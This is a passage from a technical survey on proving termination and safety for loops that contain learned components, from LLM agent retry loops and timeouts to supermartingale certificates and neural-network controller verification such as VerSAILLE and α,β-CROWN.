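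Without such enforcement, a quantity that usually falls is not a variant. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. The harness converts each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and stops the loop when the distance between consecutive drafts has been below 0.06 twice in a row.

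An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision was a *contraction*, a function that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor below 1. Repeated revision would then converge, and the factor would bound the number of rounds. For example, if each distance were at most half the previous one, a first distance of 0.144 would guarantee a stop by round 5. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that language models have such a factor, and because they may answer differently each time. In the tests, the distance fell on average, but it fell in every round in only about 5% of the runs.

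Under the theorem that replaced it, the loop ends within $T_{\max}$ rounds, even if an adversary writes the drafts. The proof again relies on the attempt counter. Shrivastava calls the theorem machine-checked, but only in the sense that a test suite exercises the code, not that a proof assistant has verified the argument. In round 1, the printed stopping function returns "continue" before testing the limit, so it would not stop the loop if the limit were one round. The theorem still holds because the enclosing loop counts to the same limit.

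### Making each call return

All these bounds count calls or rounds, so they don't guarantee termination if a call never returns. A *preemptive* timeout handles this case by interrupting the call while it is running. The harness starts the worker as a separate process, waits until the deadline at most, and has the operating system kill the process if it is still running.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own harness compared the elapsed time with the limit only between attempts, so a loop with a 120 s limit let one attempt run for more than 300 s. The attempt stopped only because an unrelated 300 s default applied to the process. The "as long as" construct has a similar weakness, because it tests its condition between assignments and cannot act if time never advances.

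Most of the time limits turned out to be too short once they were enforced. Of the 69 loops in the catalogue, 65 allowed 60 s for ten attempts, but with real agents the median time for one attempt was 48.3 s. The loops now allow 90 s per attempt, plus a reserve in which the worker can write down what it has done.

The gate needs a timeout too. Their harness lets a running check continue after the overall limit $W$ has passed, because a check stopped halfway gives no verdict. If a check can take at most $G$, the whole run takes at most $W + G$. By default $G$ equals $W$, so a run can last twice as long as its stated limit. If a programmer sets up a loop in code without a time limit, its gate has none either, and a check that hangs will hang the loop.

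If every call has a timeout, a bound on the number of attempts also bounds the total time. If the worker may take 120 s and the gate 60 s, the 27 attempts in the example take at most 27 × 180 s, or 81 minutes, plus the harness's own running time. A run that waits for a person's approval has no such bound, and the theorem of Bhardwaj and colleagues doesn't cover it.

A software timeout relies on the operating system, which can also hang. Embedded controllers therefore often have a *watchdog*, a hardware counter that restarts the processor unless the software resets the counter in time. The program should reset it only after completing a full cycle. If a separate timer routine resets it, the watchdog may not restart the processor when the main loop hangs. The car keeps moving during a restart, so the safety distance has to allow for that time.

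*Worst-case execution time* analysis calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take on a particular processor, so it can prove that a feedforward network returns in time. It is useful even when there is a timeout, because the code that runs after the timeout has to finish in time too. If stopping the network and applying the brakes takes up to 20 ms, the network can use at most 480 ms of the car's half-second cycle.

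Killing a process does not undo what it has already done, such as writing half a file or sending a request that another computer is still processing. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* notes that a harness can freely repeat a call that only reads data, but not one that writes to a database. A safety invariant for a loop with a timeout must therefore hold at every moment when the timeout could occur, and the next attempt must be able to start from whatever state the killed process left.

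### A loop that ends may still fail

A loop with a limit of zero attempts always terminates but does nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a less obvious case from their own work, in which a loop used up all its attempts on every run and then reported that it had stopped, as the theorem predicts. The agent had been returning empty output the whole time, but the log did not record this.

A round limit guarantees that the loop returns a draft, but not that it returns the best one it produced. On Shrivastava's 60 test questions, the draft after six rounds had an average quality score of 0.670, compared with 0.700 for the first draft, though this difference may be due to chance. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have given 0.785. Part of that gain must be noise, because a language model assigned the scores and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

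In Dijkstra's notation, let *accepted* mean that the gate has passed the result, and *gave up* that the harness has reported failure. With a limit on attempts and a timeout on every call, one can prove

$$wp(\text{loop},\; \textit{accepted} \vee \textit{gave up}) = \text{true}.$$

This is a total-correctness result, and it is useful if other programs can tell the two outcomes apart. Only measurement can show how often the gate accepts bad work. However large the limit, we cannot prove $wp(\text{loop}, \textit{accepted})$ for an unrestricted component on a job that isn't already done, because the component can waste every attempt, like the agent that keeps listing the same folder. Ruling out such runs, or showing that they are unlikely, requires an assumption about the component.

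## Termination and success with a stated probability

If we know how often an unrestricted component succeeds, we can prove claims about probabilities, even though no demonic proof can show that it succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, whatever happened before, and the harness retries until one does. A run in which every attempt fails is possible, but it has probability zero, because the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $0.8^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The loop therefore ends with probability 1, which is called *almost-sure termination*.

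Almost-sure termination is weaker than termination on every run, and it does not limit how long the loop takes. Four loops show the differences:

| Loop | Ends on every run? | Ends with probability 1? | Expected number of cycles | Probability of success within 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try at most 10 times, each with a 0.2 chance of success | Yes | Yes | 4.5 | 89.3% |
| The same without a limit | No | Yes | 5 | 89.3% |
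| Start with one bug and patch until none is left, where each patch removes or adds one bug with equal probability | No | Yes | Infinite | 75.4% |
| Retry without a limit, where attempt $k$ succeeds with probability $1/(k+1)^2$ | No | No, only with probability 1/2 | Infinite | 45.5% |

The bug-fixing loop has an infinite expected length even though it ends with probability 1. Let $E$ be the expected number of patches needed to remove one bug. The first patch leaves no bugs or two, each with probability $\frac{1}{2}$, and removing two takes $2E$ patches on average. So $E = 1 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2E = 1 + E$, which no finite number satisfies.

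A finite expected number of cycles doesn't guarantee a finite expected time. Many programs wait 1 s after the first failure, 2 s after the second, 4 s after the third and so on. If each attempt fails with probability 0.8, each wait is twice as long as the one before but only a fifth less likely to be reached, so the expected waiting time is infinite. The harness can prevent this by capping the wait.

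### Quantities that fall on average

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys proofs of such claims for a neural network that controls a noisy plant. The next state is $f(x, \pi(x), \omega)$, where $x$ is the current state, $\pi$ is the network and $\omega$ is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The disturbance has a known distribution and is independent from cycle to cycle. The network is deterministic, but if a component samples its outputs, one can include the sampler's random draw in $\omega$.

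A variant has to fall in every cycle. A *ranking supermartingale* may rise in some cycles, as long as it falls by a fixed amount on average. It is a continuous function $V$ from states to numbers such that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

- $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state $x$, and
- $V(x) \ge \mathbb{E}[V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega))] + \varepsilon$ in every state outside the target set.

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every initial state. The expected number of cycles is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, because $V$ starts at $V(x_0)$, decreases by at least $\varepsilon$ per cycle on average and cannot go below zero.

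For example, suppose each patch removes a bug with probability 0.6 and adds one with probability 0.4. Each patch then reduces the number of bugs by 0.2 on average, so an agent that starts with 5 bugs needs at most 25 patches on average. If the two probabilities are equal, the number of bugs stays the same on average. No other choice of $V$ helps, because it would imply that the expected number of patches is finite, when it is actually infinite.

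A *reach-avoid supermartingale* also covers safety. Given a target set, an unsafe set and a probability $p < 1$, it has to meet four conditions:

- $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
- $V(x) \le 1$ in every initial state.
- $V(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
- $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average from every state outside the target where $V(x) \le 1/(1-p)$.

Then, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and plays only games that are fair or worse. The chance that this gambler ever holds 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average holding would exceed 1 euro. Similarly, $V$ starts at 1 or less, so it reaches $1/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$. Because of the decrease by $\varepsilon$, the probability that a run never reaches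 either set is zero.

Suppose the agent starts with 5 bugs and must never reach 10. Let $V(n) = 1.4^{\,n-5}$, where $n$ is the number of bugs. Each patch multiplies $V$ by $0.4 \times 1.4 + 0.6/1.4 \approx 0.989$ on average, so $V$ falls on average. $V$ is 1 at the start and 5.38 at 10 bugs, so the probability of success is at least $1 - 1/5.38 = 81.4\%$. The exact probability is 88.4%.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) gets a better bound from the same kind of function. If $V$ shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ on average in each cycle, and the system needs at least $N$ cycles to become unsafe, the probability of failure is at most $(1-p)\gamma^N$. In the example, this raises the lower bound on the probability of success from 81.4% to 82.4%.

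### Training a controller and its certificate together

For a neural network controller, nobody can usually guess a suitable $V$. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, a paper from 2022, therefore makes $V$ a second neural network and trains it together with the controller. The method works as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an initial controller, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe set. The program also places a grid of points over the state space.
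2. A *learner* adjusts both networks to reduce a loss that is positive wherever $V$ violates a condition at one of its training points. It estimates the average next value of $V$ from random samples of the disturbance.
3. A *verifier* tries to prove that the conditions hold in every state.
4. If the proof fails, the verifier adds the points where it failed to the training data, and the learner continues from there. The process ends when the verifier succeeds or time runs out.

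The verifier must also cover the states between grid points. For the conditions on initial and unsafe states, it feeds a whole grid cell through the network and calculates a range that contains every possible output. For the average decrease, it checks a stricter condition at the grid points:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega))] < V(x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\,(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1).$$

Here $\tau$ is the grid spacing, and $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast each function can change. The average has no general formula, so the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells and uses the largest value $V$ could take in each.

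If $L_V = 5$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 3$, then $K = 25$. With a spacing of 0.01, $V$ must fall by more than 0.25 at every point checked, which is a lot for a function that starts at 1 or less. A spacing of 0.001 reduces the required drop to 0.025 but needs 100 times as many grid points in two dimensions and a million times as many in six. The learner therefore also penalises large Lipschitz constants.

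The method can also verify an existing controller if the learner keeps the controller's weights fixed and trains only $V$. If time runs out, however, we learn nothing about whether the controller is safe. The proof also requires a bounded state space, a known and continuous $f$ and a known distribution of disturbances, and a coding agent's files and conversation do not meet these requirements.

### Systems tested and bounds obtained

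Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a two-dimensional floor plan with nine rooms, where random noise disturbs every step. The agent has to cross from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. They could not verify a single controller for the whole route within the time limit. They divided the task into shorter journeys between rooms, allowed four hours for each, and verified nine of them, with lower bounds on the probability of success between 57.7% and 75.1%. Three of these journeys connect the start to the goal, and multiplying their bounds gives about 33% for the whole route. The agent never hits a wall in the paper's simulated runs, so the true probability is probably much higher.

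High probabilities are difficult to prove because $V$ has to be steep. For $p = 99.9999\%$, it must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least a million in the unsafe ones, which requires large Lipschitz constants and therefore a fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to represent the logarithm of $V$ instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, and calculates tighter Lipschitz constants. With these changes, it verifies controllers at probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

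Later work has mostly broadened the range of claims. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists proof rules for specifications about infinite runs, such as "return to the charger again and again". It also cites completeness results, which show that a certificate must exist if the claim is true, although training may not find it. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) addresses models with unknown parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses checks during operation. Probabilistic shields also use a probabilistic model during operation, but to block risky actions. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025), a talk about this line of research, describes scaling up as an open problem.

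### A language model and a verifier as a Markov chain

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply a much simpler model to a loop in which a language model writes a program and a formal verifier checks it. The four stages are generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and passing a solver's final check. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$. If it succeeds, the loop moves to the next stage; otherwise, it repeats the same one. The model is an *absorbing Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one and the process stays in the final state, "verified", once it gets there.

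Let $M$ be the expected number of attempts at one stage. One attempt is always necessary, and with probability $1-\delta$ the stage starts again, so $M = 1 + (1-\delta)M$ and $M = 1/\delta$. Four stages take $4/\delta$ attempts on average, which is 20 for $\delta = 0.2$. The number of stages left is a ranking supermartingale that starts at 4 and falls by $\delta$ on average with each attempt, which also gives $4/\delta$.

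The paper also prints the formula $(4-3\delta)/\delta$ for this chain, which gives 17 for $\delta = 0.2$. This doesn't follow from the chain as defined, but it is correct for a slightly different way of counting. Suppose one iteration continues through the stages until an attempt fails, and the next iteration resumes at the failed stage. Every iteration except the last then contains exactly one failure. Each stage has $1/\delta - 1$ failures on average, so the expected number of iterations is

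$$4\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right) + 1 = \frac{4 - 3\delta}{\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$, this is 16 failures plus the final iteration. Either way, the loop makes 20 attempts on average, so an operator who pays per attempt should budget for 20.

Dantas and colleagues simulated 90,000 runs, 10,000 for each of nine values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and all of them finished within 1,000 steps. For $\delta = 0.2$, the average was 19.9 steps, close to $4/\delta = 20$, and 99% of runs needed 47 or fewer. The simulation only draws random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, so it confirms the arithmetic of $4/\delta$ but provides no evidence about language models. Dantas and colleagues leave testing them to future work.

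The paper's formula for setting a timeout is wrong even if the model is right. It bounds the probability of needing more than $k$ steps by a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$, where the constant is at most 20 for $\delta = 0.2$ under the usual definitions. An engineer who accepts a 1% risk of stopping too early would choose a limit of 35 steps. The actual risk at 35 steps is 6.1%, because a run is unfinished whenever it has had fewer than four successes, not only when it has had none. The correct limit is 47, as in the simulation.

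### Testing the premises

**$\delta$ is above zero.** This premise is false if the specification is impossible to meet or the solver can never finish the proof. One success shows that $\delta$ was above zero for that task and stage, but no number of failed retries can show that it is zero.

**$\delta$ stays constant.** The proof needs only that the chance of success is at least some fixed $c > 0$ at every attempt, whatever happened before. The expected number of attempts is then at most $4/c$. A chance that merely stays above zero isn't enough. If attempt $k$ succeeds with probability $1/(k+1)$, the loop ends with probability 1 but its expected length is infinite. If the probability is $1/(k+1)^2$, as in the earlier table, half of all runs never end.

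Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate may drift as the conversation grows. They suggest measuring it over a sliding window and clearing the conversation or raising the sampling temperature if the rate falls below 0.3. If the window contains 20 attempts and the true rate stays at 0.4, the measured rate will be below 0.3 about 13% of the time by chance. An average run at this rate also lasts only 10 attempts, so it would end before filling the window. Nobody has shown that clearing the conversation or raising the temperature restores the original rate.

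The chain also assumes that work never returns to an earlier stage, but a change that fixes an invariant may stop the program from compiling. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the loop would need four successes in a row. For $\delta = 0.2$, the expected number of attempts would rise from 20 to 780.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) measures such damage in loops where a language model, rather than a formal verifier, judges the answers. In a favourable setting, a repair corrected a wrong answer with probability 0.423 and spoiled a correct one with probability 0.020. In a deliberately difficult setting with another model, the probabilities were 0.014 and 0.862. If a loop kept rewriting every answer and these rates stayed fixed, the share of correct answers would settle at about 95% in the favourable setting and 2% in the difficult one.

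**Attempts may not be independent.** A deterministic component that fails on a prompt will fail again on the same prompt, even if it solves most tasks on the first attempt. Adding the error message changes the prompt, but the model may still repeat its approach, and the failed attempts remain in the conversation, where they can influence later ones.

The estimate of $4/\delta$ attempts assumes that **$\delta$ is the same for all tasks**. Suppose instead that $\delta$ is 0 for 5% of tasks and 0.2 for the rest. Using the average, 0.19, gives an estimate of $4/0.19 \approx 21$ attempts. But 5% of runs never finish, so the loop doesn't end with probability 1 and its expected length is infinite. With a limit of 47 attempts, it succeeds on about 94% of tasks, and no limit can raise this above 95%. Retrying also becomes less worthwhile with each failure, because the task is more likely to be impossible: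 after 20 failures at the first stage, that probability has risen from 5% to 82%.

Results from Bjarnason and colleagues show a similar pattern in real agents. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of solved tasks from 34.4% to only 52.9%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the share would have reached 88%. The attempts were separate runs, so the gap probably arises because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others.

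Dantas and colleagues support their model with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88. Some of these are shares of tasks solved, such as 0.657, the share of theorems that two proof-writing systems proved together. Such a figure doesn't give the chance that another attempt at the same theorem will succeed.

If the stages have different success rates $\delta_i$, the expected number of attempts is the sum of $1/\delta_i$ over the stages. For three stages with a rate of 0.9 and one with a rate of 0.1, the sum is 13.3. Using the average rate of 0.7 for all four stages would give only 5.7.

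### Estimating the probability from runs

An engineer can avoid most of these premises by measuring the whole loop with its limit in place. The engineer chooses tasks at random from those the loop will face, runs the loop once on each and counts the successes. The result then includes easy, hard and impossible tasks in the right proportions.

A 95% lower confidence bound is calculated by a method whose result exceeds the true probability in at most 5% of samples. Suppose the loop succeeds on 94 of 100 tasks. If its true success probability were 88.5%, a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time, so the bound is 88.5%. With no failures in $n$ runs, the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$. A bound of 99% therefore requires 299 runs without a failure, and a bound of 99.9999%, the probability that Badings and colleagues proved for their models, requires about three million.

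The runs have to be independent, so running 10 tasks 30 times each is not equivalent to running 300 different tasks. If 5% of tasks are impossible, a random sample of 10 contains none of them 60% of the time, and more runs of the same tasks would not reveal the problem. Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the best one also needs fresh tasks for the final measurement, because that prompt's higher score may be partly luck.

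Sampling cannot establish almost-sure termination. Žikelić and colleagues note that statistical methods usually require a fixed time limit or a finite point after which the outcome is certain.

The bound applies only to the loop and tasks that the engineer sampled. A new model version, prompt or tool can change the success rate, so each requires a new measurement. A different mix of tasks can change it too. If the loop succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, its overall rate is 77.5% on a sample in which half the tasks are hard, but it falls to 63.5% if users later submit 90% hard tasks. An engineer who measured the two groups separately can recalculate the rate for a new mix, but not if the mix includes a kind of task that was missing from the sample. The bound also does not cover attackers, who can choose tasks on which the loop fails.

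Supermartingale certificates have similar limits. Engineers who retrain the controller can run the verifier again on the new weights, but the verifier cannot detect when real disturbances become stronger than the model assumed, because their distribution is one of its inputs.

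## Assumptions about the component and how they are checked

A proof about a control loop has to assume something about $C(s)$, the set of outputs that the learned component may produce in state $s$. A smaller set is a stronger assumption, which proves more but is harder to justify. For the car that approaches an obstacle and makes a decision every half-second, the main options are:

| Assumption | $C(s)$ | What follows for the car | Who has to justify it |
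|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any output at any time, or no output | Only what the rest of the loop enforces, such as braking when a timer expires | Nobody, as far as the component is concerned |
| Right type, in time | Any real number, before the deadline | Every cycle gets a decision, which may be a fatal one | A parser or type checker, plus a timing analysis |
| Within a range | −5 to 2 m/s² | From 10 m/s, it covers at most 5.25 m in the next cycle | The network's last layer, or code that clips the output |
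| Inside a control envelope | The permitted set $P(s)$ | It never hits the obstacle, however long it drives | A network verifier before deployment, or a shield at run time |
| Exact behaviour | The single value $\pi(s)$ | Anything that is true of this network in the model | Whoever installs the same weights with the same arithmetic |

The last assumption is the strongest, but it only helps if the network's outputs turn out to be good ones.

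A range is easy to justify but is rarely enough to prove safety, because it is the same in every state. A narrow range can be enough, but it may restrict the car too much. If the car always brakes at between 2.5 and 5 m/s², it stops from 10 m/s within 20 m, but it can never speed up. A control envelope lets the permitted range depend on the state, so the car may accelerate when the gap is large enough.

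Staying within the car's envelope doesn't guarantee that the car ever stops, because the envelope permits coasting whenever the gap is large. A designer could also require the component to brake at 1 m/s² or more once the gap is under 50 m. A car that reaches this point at 10 m/s then stops within 20 cycles. Mitsch proposes a general version of this requirement in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*. It summarizes the network by dividing the states into scenarios and listing the outputs that the network may give in each. A theorem prover then analyses the loop using this summary in place of the network's weights, while a separate tool checks the summary against the network.

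### Contracts and circular reasoning

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides a proof among the parts of a system. Each part has a *contract*, which pairs an assumption about its inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The contract for the car's component assumes that the gap is at least the stopping distance and guarantees an acceleration in $P(s)$. The contract for the plant assumes an acceleration in $P(s)$ and guarantees that the gap is still at least the stopping distance at the end of the cycle.

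Each of the car's contracts assumes what the other guarantees, but the argument is not circular because the contracts refer to different times. The first state satisfies the invariant, so the first action is safe, so the second state satisfies the invariant, and so on for every later cycle. Without this ordering in time, "A if B" and "B if A" would prove neither A nor B, since both statements hold when A and B are false.

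Liveness properties have no such first failure. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and each has the contract "if the other car crosses, this one crosses too". Both contracts hold if neither car ever moves. To prove that both cross, we need something that breaks the symmetry, such as a rule that the car from the north goes first.

Choosing the states on which to check a network is also circular, because the check should cover the states the network will visit, and those depend on what it does. Suppose a verifier proves that the network acts safely whenever the gap is at least 12 m and the speed is at most 10 m/s. From 12 m at 10 m/s, one step of full braking leaves a gap of 7.625 m. The car is still safe, but it has left the checked region, so the proof doesn't cover the network's second decision. The region therefore has to be an invariant, such as "the gap is at least the stopping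 distance".

Even with an invariant, the guarantee holds only while the other assumptions do. If the car hits a patch of ice and no longer has room to stop, the component's contract doesn't apply and the network may accelerate, so it is worth adding a second contract that requires full braking in every state outside the invariant. This can't prevent every crash, but it reduces the speed at impact.

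Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, apply contracts to longer stretches of driving. They simulate a small racing car that steers by 1,081 laser distance readings on tracks made of five kinds of segment, such as straights and sharp right turns. A separate network drives each kind of segment, and a further network predicts which kind comes next. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region. The proof has two parts:

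- From any state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a bounded number of steps without touching a wall.
- The exit region of each kind of segment leads into the entry region of every kind that may follow.

Together, the parts of the proof show that the car safely completes any finite sequence of segments, including tracks designed after the proof was made. The first part has to cover the whole controller because the predicting network may be wrong. For example, in a corridor that ends in a sharp turn, the lasers may not reach the corner at first, so the car drives as if on a straight.

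### From a proved envelope to a network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method for proving that a given network stays inside an envelope. The paper's main example is a car following another car that travels at constant speed.

1. An engineer writes a control envelope and proves it safe in differential dynamic logic. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations if they pass a test like the three-term sum from the earlier examples. The invariant $\zeta_s$ states that the gap is positive and at least the stopping distance, based on the cars' relative speed. The proof covers any number of cycles.
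2. A tool called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula $\zeta_c(s, a)$, which is true only if the envelope permits action $a$ in state $s$. The formula contains arithmetic but no programs or differential equations.
3. A network verifier searches for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's action breaks the formula:

$$\zeta_s(s) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\zeta_c(s, \pi(s)).$$

4. If no such state exists, a theorem allows the engineer to put the network in the envelope's place. For initial condition $\varphi$ and safety condition $\psi$, the result is

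$$\varphi \to [(\alpha_\pi; \text{plant})^*]\,\psi,$$

where $\alpha_\pi$ is a program that computes exactly what the network computes.

The theorem's proof is the same induction over cycles that resolved the circular contracts. The network verifier therefore checks one decision at a time and needs no model of how the car moves, and the theorem prover does not use the network's weights.

This method also detects one of the vacuous proofs described earlier, in which the controller had no permitted action at a gap of 11 m. If no action satisfies $\zeta_c$ in some state that satisfies the invariant, every network violates the formula there, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The method does not detect a proof that is vacuous because the environment moves out of the way. The flaw is then in the envelope's own proof, and the theorem transfers the result to the network anyway.

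A network with two ReLU units shows what the verifier has to do. A *ReLU* unit outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that at 10 m/s and gap $g$, the network requests

$$a = -5 + \text{ReLU}(g - 10) - \text{ReLU}(g - 17).$$

This is full braking up to 10 m and full acceleration from 17 m, with a straight line in between. The network looks sensible, and it passes tests at 10, 12.5, 15 and 20 m. Between 10 and 17 m, the request is $a = g - 15$, while the three-term sum at this speed simplifies to a required gap of $15 + 1.125a + 0.025a^2$. Substituting $g = 15 + a$ gives a margin of

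$$-a\,(0.125 + 0.025a),$$

which is negative for every $a$ above zero. The network is unsafe at every gap between 15 m and 17.35 m. At 16 m, for instance, it requests 1 m/s², which needs 16.15 m. Reducing the slope by 5%, so that the request rises by 0.95 m/s² per metre up to the maximum of 2, removes all the counterexamples at this speed.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the required gap contains a squared term. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm, Mosaic, for networks made of linear pieces. It divides the possible inputs into regions, replaces each curved condition with straight lines chosen so that no real violation is missed, and sends the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns exist only because of this approximation. The network is exactly linear around each counterexample,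 as ours is between 10 and 17 m, so Mosaic can filter out the false ones by substituting the linear formula into the original condition. This leaves a small problem that an exact solver can usually decide.

### What the case studies found

For the car-following example, Teuber and colleagues trained two networks, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. Verification took between 47 and 300 s, depending on the network and the approximation. The larger network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. After two more rounds of training, which often started from those inputs, the verifier found counterexamples only at very small distances, where a backup controller can brake. At larger distances, the network is safe for a trip of any length. The model uses accelerations of up to 100, about ten times gravity if the units are metres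 and seconds, so the result applies to a benchmark and not to a real car.

The harder case is an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has six layers of 45 units. With the other aircraft in level flight and "clear of conflict" messages left out, two of the eight networks were proved safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the verifier took roughly four to five and a half hours per network to list every region of unsafe inputs. Each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions. In one example, a network has the pilot climb and then reverses the advice, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

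A third network steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, yet the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulation drew gusts at random, and the sequences that cause a crash almost never occur by chance. The verifier, in contrast, checks the network's actions against every sequence of gusts the model allows, including the worst ones.

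The same method would have been impractical with older tools. None of six general-purpose solvers could decide within 12 hours whether the larger car-following network was safe. The networks are small, though, with at most 270 units, and someone has to supply the envelope and its invariant. For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took both from earlier work.

### Proofs without an envelope

*Closed-loop reachability analysis* needs no envelope. Starting from a set of initial states, a tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one cycle, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the cycles computed. The exact sets are too complicated to compute, so the tool uses slightly larger ones, and the excess accumulates over time. According to Mitsch, this limits guarantees in practice to a few seconds, which is of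 little use for a flight that lasts hours.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the current benchmarks for such tools. Four tools took part in the 2026 comparison, which used the same 12 problems as the year before. In the cruise-control problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car, and the tools must determine whether the car keeps a safe distance for 5 s, or 50 decisions, after the car in front brakes. The controlled car's initial position may vary by 1 m and its initial speed by 0.2 m/s. In another problem, a network with one layer of 500 units has to park a simulated vehicle within 10 s. Reachability analysis can prove directly that such goals are met, whereas a safety envelope only prevents harm.

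The tool immrax, one of the four, models the network as updating its output continuously. The real controller in these problems holds each output until the next sample, so a proof from immrax applies to a slightly different loop.

Teuber and colleagues ran four reachability tools on their larger car-following network. Only NNV proved anything. It took 711 s to prove the car safe for 0.1 s, starting from 0.009% of the states that VerSAILLE covered. They also tried to use NNV for an unlimited-time proof by checking that no run leaves the invariant. This required straight-line approximations of the invariant's curved edge. With one choice of settings, the check passed for the network that was known to crash, because the approximation had left out the states near the edge, which are the most dangerous.

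Certificates also give results for unlimited time. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ in every cycle. With $\kappa = 0.1$, it falls from 1 to 0.01 within 44 cycles. The system keeps getting closer to the target but may never reach it exactly, like the car that keeps halving its speed. A *barrier function* is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge, and the proof shows that the system can't cross the edge. These certificates don't involve probabilities, unlike those in the previous section.

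Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to check both kinds with α,β-CROWN, a network verifier that runs on graphics processors. The verifier accepts only boxes, that is, a separate range for each variable, while the region where $V$ is below some level $\rho$ is usually curved. For every state in a box around the region, the verifier therefore checks that

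$$\big(V(\text{next}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \;\wedge\; \text{next is in the box}\big) \;\vee\; V(x) \ge \rho.$$

States outside the region satisfy the condition automatically. From any state inside the region, $V$ falls and the system stays in the box, so the next state is also inside the region. The condition therefore proves that the region is invariant, a property the checked region in the 12 m example lacked.

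To check such a condition, α,β-CROWN encloses each curved or bent function between two straight lines. For example, the function $\text{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 3$ lies between 3 and $x + 3$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 0.5$, the upper line is too high by 0.5. If that gap is too large for the proof, the verifier splits the range at 0.5. The function is a straight line on each half, so the new bounds are exact. In larger problems, the verifier keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out, and it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

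Someone still has to find $V$, usually by training it together with the controller. Training can also use the verifier's bounds directly to make the networks easier to verify. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, verification was five times faster after this kind of training than after training on counterexamples alone.

### How reliable network verifiers are

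Neural network verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. The competition covers networks in isolation, as in VerSAILLE's third step, not whole control loops.

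A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a low number of penalties is limited evidence that the tools are sound. One competing tool, ACT, looks for errors in the bounds it computes by running a network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie within them.

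Many verification algorithms treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the network that runs uses floating-point numbers, so rounding can make it unclear what counts as a correct answer. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because a property may hold under the exact limits but fail under the relaxed ones.

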